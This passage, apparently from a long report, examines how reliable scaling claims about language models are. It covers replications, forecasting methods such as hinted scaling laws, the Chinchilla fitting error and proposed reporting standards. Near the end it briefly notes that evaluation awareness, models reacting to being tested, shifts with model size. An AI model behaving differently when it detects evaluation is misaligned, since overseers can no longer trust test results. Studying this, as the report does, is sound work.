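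The MiniMax results show how unequal samples can create an apparent trend. M2.1 averages 0.96 for consistency over three prompts and M2.7 averages 0.70 over six, but both were perfectly consistent on the two prompts they share. Their version numbers also suggest successive releases rather than two sizes of one design. The Mistral models have different product names and may not share a recipe either. Under a strict definition of a model family, Sarkar has one clear comparison of sizes, and he rightly claims only that scaling up can make consistency worse. The full study can no longer be repeated because the provider withdrew four of the study's eight models within ten weeks.

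### A weakness that fades with size

Some size effects remain after these checks. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with correct working, but replaced the last line with a wrong answer and then asked for the final answer. A model that follows the working should ignore the last line.

Three Qwen 2.5 models received the same 100 problems in the same format. The 7B model gave the planted wrong answer 59 times (95% interval 49% to 68%), the 14B model 6 times (3% to 12%) and the 32B model once (0.2% to 5%). The drop between 7B and 14B is far too large to be sampling error. The drop from 14B to 32B could be chance, since the p-value is 0.06 even if the two models' errors overlap in the way that most favours a real difference.

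The 32B model could answer 30 of the 100 problems without the working. On the other 70, it gave the right answer 93% of the time when it had the working, and followed the wrong line only once. It was therefore getting those answers from the working rather than solving the problems itself.

Garcia sometimes starts the sequence at 100% for the 7B model, but that figure comes from a different prompt format and ignores minus signs in the answers. With minus signs taken into account, the model repeated the planted number 30% of the time in that format, though it never gave the right answer under either count. The 3B model's 63% also comes from that format, so it can't extend the sequence to smaller sizes.

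The decline also appears in Qwen3, where the rate fell from 73% at 8B to 48% at 14B, a difference well beyond sampling error. However, the size at which the weakness disappears differs between model families. At about 14 billion parameters, the rate was 6% in Qwen 2.5, 30% in Microsoft's Phi-4 and 48% in Qwen3, which Garcia tested in the harder format.

Whether size itself caused the decline is less certain. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% after instruction training. If that training works better on larger models, or if Alibaba gave them more of it, the training could explain part of the decline. Running the same 100 problems on the 14B and 32B base models would show how much.

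## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Extrapolation is the hardest of the four claims to support. Anyone who doubts a replication or a trend can test the same models again, but a forecast is often about a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecast can fail because the trend was never real, the forecaster fitted the wrong kind of curve, or the trend changes beyond the largest model tested.

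Even with the right formula, uncertainty grows quickly as predictions move beyond the measured sizes. In the invented laboratory's slow climb, which reached 34 right answers out of 100 at 16B, the logistic regression described earlier predicts 36% accuracy for a 32B model, with a 95% interval of 28% to 46%. For a model with about a trillion parameters, six doublings beyond 16B, it predicts 51%, with an interval of 30% to 72%, which is so wide that it would be hard to plan a training run around the prediction.

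Choosing between two sets of training data is easier, because the laboratory only has to know which one will produce the better large model.

### Which recipe will win

*Signal and Noise* measures how often small models give the right answer to this easier question. Its measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of recipes that small and large models rank in the same order:

D = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[ sign(B(s_a) − B(s_b)) = sign(B(m_a) − B(m_b)) ]

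P is the set of pairs of recipes, B is the score on a benchmark, and s_a and m_a are the small and large models trained with recipe a. The bracket is 1 if the two recipes rank in the same order at both sizes and 0 if they don't, so guessing gives 50% on average. If two recipes score 30% and 33% in small models and 61% and 62% in large ones, the small models' scores identify the better recipe, even though they aren't enough to predict the large models' scores.

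The researchers used models from DataDecide, trained on 25 different collections of text at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The 25 collections form 300 pairs to compare at each size, and the researchers treated the ranking at 1 billion parameters as the correct one. The largest models have about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest and took roughly 280 times as much compute to train.

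Decision accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal recipes makes almost no difference, but choosing a much worse one could waste a large training run. The risk of relying on a benchmark with 80% decision accuracy therefore depends on how much the recipes differ in the 20% of pairs it gets wrong.

### Signal and noise

Small models are more likely to rank recipes correctly if their scores are far apart and don't fluctuate much. The researchers measured the two properties separately:

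signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄

noise = √( Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

The m values are the final scores of different models trained with similar compute when calculating the signal, and the scores of the last n saved copies of one model when calculating the noise. Dividing by the average, m̄, makes benchmarks with different units comparable. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

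Suppose 25 recipes score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and the last copies of a typical model have a standard deviation of half a point. The signal is 0.18, the noise is 0.015 and the ratio is 12. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the ratio would be 3, and the benchmark would be useless for choosing a recipe, because the best and worst of 25 equally good models would differ by about four standard deviations through luck alone. This assumes that scores vary as much between models as between copies of one model.

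Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with it across benchmarks, which accounts for 63% of the variation. This correlation is slightly inflated, since the researchers chose their measure of spread over about 20 others because it gave the highest correlation, though many of the others gave similar results.

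Measuring noise from saved copies takes almost no extra work, since developers save them anyway. To check this shortcut, the researchers trained 20 more 1B models, ten that differed in their starting weights and ten in their data order. Across benchmarks, the noise between copies explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. A developer can therefore use the copies to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but not how a run with another seed would have turned out.

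Noise also limits how well anyone can forecast a score. The researchers used small models to predict a 13B model's scores on 30 benchmarks. The prediction errors had a correlation of 0.653 with the noise in the scores of the model's last 30 saved copies. If a model's score moves by 2 points from one copy to the next, a forecast within half a point of the final copy's score is partly luck.

### Getting more out of small models

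The remedy with the largest effect was to change the metric. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm (in base 2) of the probability the model gives to the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It is a continuous metric, so it can register progress in models that never produce a right answer. Here are results for six benchmarks, with 150M models predicting the ranking of 1B models:

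| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

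With the usual scoring, decision accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks was no better than chance. Scoring by bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of all benchmarks tested.

Some of this gain comes from changing what the small models are used to predict. The formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric for small and large models, so the 90% on Minerva MATH means that small models predict which 1B model will assign a higher probability to correct solutions. That may not be the model that solves the most problems. Checking this would require larger models, because these 1B models solve so few problems that ranking them by the number solved is mostly noise.

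Bits per byte was also less reliable for forecasting scores. It reduced the forecasting error on 73% of benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test.

Another remedy is to average the scores of a model's last few training checkpoints. Doing this for both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy on most individual benchmarks changed by less than a point. The gain is small, but averaging requires no extra training.

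The researchers also tried dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6%, even though the test had far fewer questions. Some of the dropped subjects may be noisy because their questions contain errors. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about 7 expected by chance. But a test of 16 subjects no longer measures knowledge across all 57, and a developer who cares about law or medicine can't drop those subjects just because they are noisy.

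### Eighteen tasks out of 46

For early warning of dangerous abilities, safety teams need the score itself. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* asks how often small models can provide it. The researchers took results on 46 tasks from models that another team had trained, and checked which tasks followed a simple formula:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

In this formula, y is the score on the task, x is the loss on held-out text, and the other letters are constants. If the formula holds, plotting the score against the transformed loss gives a straight line, which we can extend to estimate the score of a larger model whose loss is predictable.

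Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted well. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five kinds. Scores on inverse scaling tasks fell as the loss improved, and scores on nonmonotonic tasks changed direction. Scores on noisy tasks improved, but too erratically for a useful forecast, and scores on trendless tasks showed no pattern. Scores on breakthrough tasks stayed flat and then rose steeply, which an S-shaped curve described better than a straight line.

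The choice of held-out text could also change the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A developer who compares recipes by their scores at a given loss could therefore pick either one, depending on the held-out text.

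### How firm is the 39%?

The researchers grouped the tasks by the shape of their plotted curves and gave no numerical cut-off for a good fit, so another reader might group some tasks differently. Moving five borderline tasks one way or the other would change the share to 28% or 50%. Even if everyone agreed on the grouping, 46 tasks are a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 26% to 54%. That interval assumes the tasks are independent and randomly selected, which they aren't.

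The labels also depend on both the models and the tests. Sampling error can make a task with few questions look noisy or trendless even if accuracy rises steadily. A different formula might predict a breakthrough if some of the models are already past the bend in the curve.

A larger problem is the narrow range of model sizes. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so many of the tasks were probably too hard for most of them. The team that trained these models had based its forecasts on only 17 of the 46 tasks, the ones on which models in this range scored above chance. Those may not be the same tasks as the 18 that fitted well, but the similar counts suggest that many of the others fitted poorly because the models scored no better than chance on them.

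Comparing the original experiments with DataDecide's supports this. Ten tasks appear in both, and three of those had clearly different curves. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in DataDecide, where the models covered a small range of losses, but showed a clearer trend in the original experiments, which covered a wider range. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

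The third case is harder to explain by the range of model sizes. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the original experiments but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two teams used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options, any of which could explain the difference. A wider range would probably raise the 39%, but it wouldn't make every task predictable.

The researchers limit their conclusion to current practice and expect better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. At least four groups have tried to develop such methods, which differ in what a forecaster needs before starting.

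### Borrowing models from other families

One obstacle is that most families have only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by combining 77 public models from 21 families. They couldn't simply plot scores against compute, since some families get much more out of the same compute than others. Instead, they assumed that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on every test:

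S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

log( E / (1 − E) ) ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of numbers describing the model's abilities, C is its training compute and E is its error rate on the task of interest. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while α and β are the same for all of them. This means families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but two models with the same abilities should do equally well on the task, even if they come from different families.

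The researchers estimated S from eight standard benchmarks, using a method that finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation. The first, which is roughly an average of all the scores, captured nearly 80%, and within each model family it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

They then fitted the task formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used it to predict how the other 30 would perform. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including word unscrambling and questions in Persian, its predictions were much better than those based on compute. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still worked, which is stronger evidence than a good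 fit to models that already existed.

However, Ruan and colleagues were predicting results on one test from results on others. To predict how well the 405B model would unscramble words, they needed its scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone had to train it first. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist also requires predicting S from compute, which again means relying on the few sizes within a single family. The method is most useful for a researcher who can't afford to run an expensive test on every model, or who wants to know whether a new prompting technique will help stronger ones.

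### Straight from compute to accuracy

Many forecasts of an untrained model use two stages, first predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Apple's researchers argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that errors in the first stage grow in the second, and that predicting the score directly works better. Their formula is

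−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same shape that PassUntil used for rare successes, with compute in place of parameters. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that chance counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

They estimated chance by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores, which also covers cases where the true chance level isn't 25%.

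Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy on a four-choice test from 40% to 59%. After rescaling, Q′ rises from 0.20 to 0.45, and −log(Q′) halves from 1.6 to 0.8. Each further tenfold increase should halve −log(Q′) again, which gives accuracies of 75% and then 86%. The predicted gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, without a special rule for that limit.

The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula that lets the trend bend had an average error of 2.5 points, though each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks. In a separate comparison with two-stage forecasts, the direct formula was off by an average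 of 1.5 points and the two-stage versions by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models very well but still predicted the larger ones poorly, so a close fit does not reliably indicate an accurate forecast.

Loss is even less useful for predicting scores on multiple-choice tests, because those scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to fit scaling laws to those probabilities too.

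Apple's forecasts did not extend far in model size. The models had 20 training tokens per parameter, so 6.7 times the compute means only about 2.6 times the parameters, little more than one step in the invented family. The researchers also excluded every model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. This is sensible when plenty of models score above the cutoff, but it makes the formula useless for an ability that no model has shown yet. The researchers also found that forecasts are fragile below a minimum amount of compute, which differs for each benchmark.

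### Forecasting the rest of a training run

All of these methods assume a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to learn the shapes of the curves from examples. They used 9,504 accuracy curves, which came from testing 144 DataDecide training runs repeatedly on 66 tasks. NeuNeu's inputs are the accuracies so far, the compute spent between them, and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts later accuracies, with a range for each.

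Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining accuracies with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard S-shaped curve based on loss was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu also did well on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than any it was trained on. Its prediction ranges, meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 77.6%.

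The comparison with the S-shaped curve is uneven because the researchers fitted one curve per task to all the training runs. That curve couldn't adjust to the run it was predicting, while NeuNeu was given that run's early scores. A version of NeuNeu without any information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain comes from applying a flexible model to the run's own scores, and only a little from the token probabilities.

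NeuNeu also differs from the other methods in that it predicts the end of a run from its beginning, so a developer has to complete a fifth of the large run before getting a forecast. That is too late to decide whether to build the model, but early enough to stop a bad run. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

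### Hints for models at the floor

None of these methods solves the problem of small models that score near zero, which can be serious even when pretraining loss is predictable. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the Delphi models, reports that the team published a forecast of the largest model's pretraining loss in advance, using runs with 300 times less compute, and that it was accurate to within 0.2%. But accuracy on the benchmarks stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs.

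Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a two-stage forecast of the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using only smaller Delphi models, they got an almost flat line at zero, with an error of 16 to 24 points. Adding 11 stronger models from outside Delphi fixed the second stage, but the forecasts were still poor because the largest Delphi model is on a steep part of the curve, where a small error in the first stage becomes a large error in accuracy. A developer at the frontier wouldn't have stronger models to add.

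Their own method, hinted scaling laws, makes the test easier by degrees until the small models can do some of it. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.3 it sees a random 30% of the words.
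- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Before choosing a token, the program adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible tokens to the small model's own scores.

The worked solutions leave out the final answer, so a model can't simply copy it.

The researchers test every small model at many hint levels and fit a single formula to all the results:

accuracy = max( F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) )

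σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the base-10 logarithm of the model's compute or parameter count. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, A and B stretch it to fit the highest and lowest accuracies, and F is the floor. The forecast for a larger model on the original test uses that model's C and sets H to zero.

The formula treats help and size as interchangeable. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4. Raising the hint level from 0 to 0.5 then adds 2 to the sum in the brackets, as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A small model that gets half the help should therefore score what a model with ten times its compute would score without help. By testing the small model at many hint levels, the researchers can estimate the curve that the family's scores should follow as compute increases.

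This assumes that the exchange rate between help and compute is the same everywhere. The rate was roughly constant in the data, and the formula fitted the measured accuracies with an average error of 1.7 points for logit mixing and just over 3 points for the other two methods.

Hints are useful only if they separate models that all fail the original test, by helping the better ones more. Suppose instead that the test gives the model the right answer with probability H. A model with unhinted accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H) × a, so all models with zero unhinted accuracy have the same curve as H varies, and the hinted scores add no information to the unhinted ones.

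The same hint level must also give models of different sizes the same amount of help. With logit mixing in Qwen2.5, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at medium hint levels. The smaller models' logits favored their top choices less strongly, so the teacher's choice replaced theirs more often. When the model and teacher disagreed at H = 1, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time for the 0.5B model and 37% for the 7B. Putting the model's and teacher's logits on the same scale mostly fixed this, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem and tested it on only one benchmark.

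### How good are the hinted forecasts?

The main test used the Delphi models, which were trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The largest, with 25 billion parameters, solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. The researchers predicted its score to within 3 points using logit mixing and only the models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of its compute. The ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to the same models without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

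The researchers repeated the hinted forecast with nine sets of smaller models. The average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6, so the main result did not depend on a lucky choice of smaller models. But all nine forecasts have the same target, a single model trained once, so together they count as only one success.

Run-to-run variation had a large effect on the prediction error. The 3.3-point error comes from averaging all the available seeds at each level of compute, usually three. With only the original seed at each level, the average error was 10.2 points. Most developers train one model per size, so they should expect an error closer to 10.2 points.

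For the other families, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. They used AIME, a mathematics competition, and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions from many fields. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 points for the largest model, compared with 21 for the ordinary curve, and was more accurate in 17 of 19 cases.

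The 21 points exaggerate the advantage, because the ordinary curve is a weak baseline. Almost any S-shaped curve fits two Qwen2.5 models that both score near zero on AIME. The researchers' curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32B model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, but assuming no improvement over the second model would have been off by only about 11.

The no-change forecast, which assumes the largest model will score the same as the largest one tested so far, also does surprisingly well elsewhere. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME and Qwen3 on HLE, its median error is about 8 points over the 11 possible starting points with at least two models. The hinted forecasts still seem better, with an error of 4.3 points, though on a slightly different set of cases. Delphi is the strongest evidence for hints, because the no-change forecast is off by about 24 points there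 when made from any model below 10²² FLOPs.

Averaging the two methods also helped on Delphi because their errors happened to cancel, which may not happen elsewhere. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high.

### The cases left out

The main results cover five combinations of model family and benchmark: Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. The researchers moved three others to an appendix (Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on HLE) and did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME. Their rule was to leave out combinations where every model scored zero, which they considered trivial to predict, or where every model scored above zero.

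Leaving out Qwen3 on AIME is reasonable because its smallest model already solves 13% of the problems, so hints aren't needed to find a trend. The two HLE cases matter more. Scores there range from 2.1% to 3.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 2.0% to 3.6% for Gemma 3, and don't improve at the larger sizes. None of these scores is exactly zero, and neither is the smallest Qwen2.5 model's 0.2% on AIME, so "zero" must mean close to the floor, but the paper gives no cut-off.

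Model families whose scores stay at the floor at every size test whether a forecasting method raises false alarms. Their results are easy to predict only in hindsight, because a forecaster who has seen just the small models doesn't know whether the larger ones will improve. A method that always predicted a jump would look good on families that did jump, and only the flat families would reveal its false alarms. A safety team that wants early warning needs to know the rates of both false alarms and missed jumps, because it can't stop a training run every time a curve might be about to rise.

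Hints may be more dependable for ranking models than for predicting their scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored below 1% on AIME and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints on AIME and six on HLE. This could help a developer choose between recipes on a test that is too hard for its small models. On HLE, however, the true ranking depended on the metric. The order by average accuracy was almost unrelated to the order by how many problems a model solved at least once in 50 attempts.

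All three kinds of hint require a correct worked solution to every problem, or a teacher that can use one. This requirement is easy to meet for school mathematics but harder for long tasks that can be completed in many ways. The researchers suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there, but they have not tried this on safety tests. A forecast made this way would still assume that the developer keeps the same training recipe, and frontier developers usually change theirs from one release to the next.

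## How scaling results should be reported

Readers can check a finding about model size only if the researchers disclose enough about how they got it. Chaudhary and colleagues disclosed that they had left out the Qwen models, so Manek could test whether the omission mattered. Several groups have proposed rules for what to disclose, but each set misses some of the ways such a finding can go wrong.

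### A checklist for scaling laws

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on how performance changes with scale and counted how many gave the details that someone would need to repeat the work:

| Detail | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| How they trained the models | 40 |
| What the variables in the formula mean | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models | 29 |
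| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

At least 17 papers published a scaling law without describing how they fitted it. Most also didn't check their law in any meaningful way, for example by using it to predict the loss of a larger model.

The survey ends with a four-part checklist of what researchers should report. The first part covers their formula and its assumptions. The second covers training, including the number and sizes of the models, how researchers counted parameters and compute, and whether settings such as the learning rate changed with size. The third covers data collection, including the metric, the test data, which checkpoints they evaluated and any changes to the raw scores. The fourth covers the fitting algorithm, its starting values, any data points they dropped and how they checked the result.

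Li and colleagues tested how much these details matter by refitting scaling laws to three collections of models, varying one choice at a time. The law changed dramatically when they used the same learning rate at every size, and when they left out all models above about 100 million parameters. The second result is worrying because most of the surveyed papers trained only models below 1 billion parameters. Their conclusion that every choice they examined affects the fit is slightly too strong, because estimating compute with the standard formula of six FLOPs per parameter per token gave almost the same law as an exact count.

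The checklist would reveal a badly chosen learning rate or a convenient exclusion. But it has no items for the number of seeds, the number of test questions or the chance level, probably because most scaling laws describe loss. The hypothetical laboratory could therefore complete every item and still report its single peak at 2B as a new ability.

### The Chinchilla interval

Even a fully described fit can be wrong. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to learn how to divide compute between parameters and data, and used the answer to design Chinchilla. One of their three methods was to fit the usual formula for loss. If α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to Cᵍ, where C is compute and

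g = β / (α + β)

They reported an interval for g of 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and set aside five outliers. They estimated g at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. That gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

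One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The team had calculated the confidence interval by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data. The program stopped early each time, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely consistent. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates one term of the predicted loss by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

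These errors change the recommended model size and amount of training data. With 100 times the compute, the optimal number of parameters grows by a factor of 8.1 if g is 0.454 and 10.6 if g is 0.513. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it used for Chinchilla.

The checklist would probably not have caught the mistake. Li and colleagues' survey credits Hoffmann and colleagues with reporting their algorithm, its settings and its starting values, but readers could not tell from these that the program had stopped too soon. Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistake because they could recover the data from a chart, which was partly luck, since the chart's file format preserved exact positions and colours. If the original team had published a table of its roughly 400 losses,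 anyone could have repeated the fit in an afternoon.

### Official guidance on benchmark tests

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft groups its advice into choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems.

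Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. In its advice on analysis, the draft names two sources of uncertainty, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of questions. It also warns that the prompt format can cause variation that the analysis doesn't capture. The draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

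An evaluator who followed this advice would not report 34% without an interval. But the two sources of uncertainty are W and V in the formula for the uncertainty of a score, and T, the variation between training runs, is not one of them. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to make a claim about a model size. (NIST's AI 800-3, discussed earlier, covers the statistical methods in more depth.)

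Princeton researchers recommend treating reliability as a goal in its own right. They ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They recommend testing each task several times (they use five), reporting how much the results vary on each task, and rewording the prompts. They also want evaluators to stop presenting a single run as proof of a reliable capability. The repeated runs here all test the same trained model, so anyone reporting a "number of runs" needs to specify whether they mean training runs or test runs.

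The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the initial draft in July.

The network of nine countries and the European Union wrote this guide for outside evaluators. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule against calling a single peak in the results an emergent ability. NIST next asked for comments on a different draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

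Current practice falls well short of this guidance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the sources left out at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. Their system shows these gaps, but its list of basic settings doesn't include seeds. It also flags any two reports that differ by more than 5 points, however long the test is. With the spread of success rates in Miller's worked example, two runs of the same 100 questions would differ by that much about a third of the time.

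### Claims that have to earn their grade

Another approach is to restrict what researchers can claim until a finding has passed certain tests. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, applies this to groups of AI agents that play economic games with one another. The August 2026 benchmark grades each finding, not each model:

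| Grade | What the finding has to do |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Appear in at least one model under standard conditions |
| Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of variations on the set-up, in at least three model families, and not reverse when the payoffs no longer reward the familiar result |
| Transferable | Also match human results within a set margin, with transcripts that fit the mechanism seen in people |

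One variation, listing two actions in the opposite order, cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Across 12 models and 9,115 runs, no finding reached the top grade, and only one reached the middle grade, that agents tend to settle on a shared name for something. "Transferable" here refers to matching humans, while transfer to another model family is part of the middle grade.

This would stop a laboratory from presenting a result in one model as a general fact, but none of the grades takes neighbouring sizes into account. In a game where one player offers another a share of 100 points, the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B models of the Qwen3 family offered 50, 22, 50 and 49 points on average. Gemma 2 9B also offered 22 points, and a 7B reasoning model offered 20. Four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters offered between 47 and 60 points. A report has to include every model tested,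 because someone who saw only the three low results could conclude that models of about 8 billion parameters are stingy.

A laboratory could apply the idea to model size by calling a result exploratory until it holds up with new questions, a different question format and new training runs. The single peak at 2B has not passed any of these tests.

### Directions and levels

A correct score can also go out of date if a developer changes the model behind a product name. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, had models decide whether to give money to a partner in a game. ("Scale" in the title means the number of agents, not model size.) Models gave less after reading that the partner had kept an earlier donation, while the same report about someone else had no detectable effect. Both results held across versions of the models. But when models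 read no such report, their rate of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days, even though the model name stayed the same.

Differences are more stable than levels because a change that affects both conditions equally cancels out. Directions are also easier to reproduce because there are only two. If an effect is pure noise, one repeat will agree with the original direction half the time, and five repeats will all agree with it 3% of the time. Some directions also changed. One model version responded strongly to evidence given as a percentage, and another did not.

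A laboratory that compares two model sizes through an online service should test both on the same day with the same prompts, and report the difference, the date and the model versions. Such a comparison doesn't show that the difference has the same direction at other sizes or in other model families. Evaluation awareness, for example, changed in opposite directions with size in the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

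### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a study of model size, the plan would list the sizes, the tasks, the number of seeds, the main metric, the rules for excluding results, and the comparisons that any statistical correction will cover. The laboratory could then no longer pick the best of 120 results and present it as the one it had meant to test. It could still follow the plan exactly and get a misleading result because of a lucky training run or a flawed answer key.

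Wu and Xiao predicted that the group size at which gossip stops working would grow in direct proportion to each message's reach times its lifetime, which means an exponent of 1. Their first experiment gave 0.245, outside the range they had registered. They then removed the limit on the agents' memory, changed the threshold for failure, registered the new design and got 1.00. Because they reported the failed prediction as well as the later success, readers know that the law has support only under the amended conditions.

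Bin Tareaf posted a plan about three hours before the first recorded run but acknowledges that it did not include the grading scheme. Someone who defines "robust" after seeing the results can choose which findings qualify. A timestamp is also weaker evidence when the models are public, since researchers can test them before posting a plan. They can't do this when forecasting results for a model that doesn't exist yet, as the Delphi team did when it published a forecast of its largest model's loss.

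Reuel and colleagues found preregistration links for 0.0% of the benchmarks in their collection. This figure probably understates how often researchers preregister, because the collection's sources rarely have a place for such a link.

### A minimum report

Each of these proposals covers something the others miss. A short report can combine the parts that matter most for claims about size. Here is one for the lone peak, with an invented number of unreadable replies:

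| Item | What the laboratory would write |
|---|---|
| Sizes and tasks | 0.5B, 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B, on one task; we tested no others |
| Counts | 27, 22, 34, 26, 21 and 28 right out of 100 |
| Chance level and invalid answers | 25%; 6 unreadable replies at 0.5B and none elsewhere, all counted as wrong |
| Intervals | 25.5% to 43.7% at 2B (95% Wilson); covers the choice of questions, not training |
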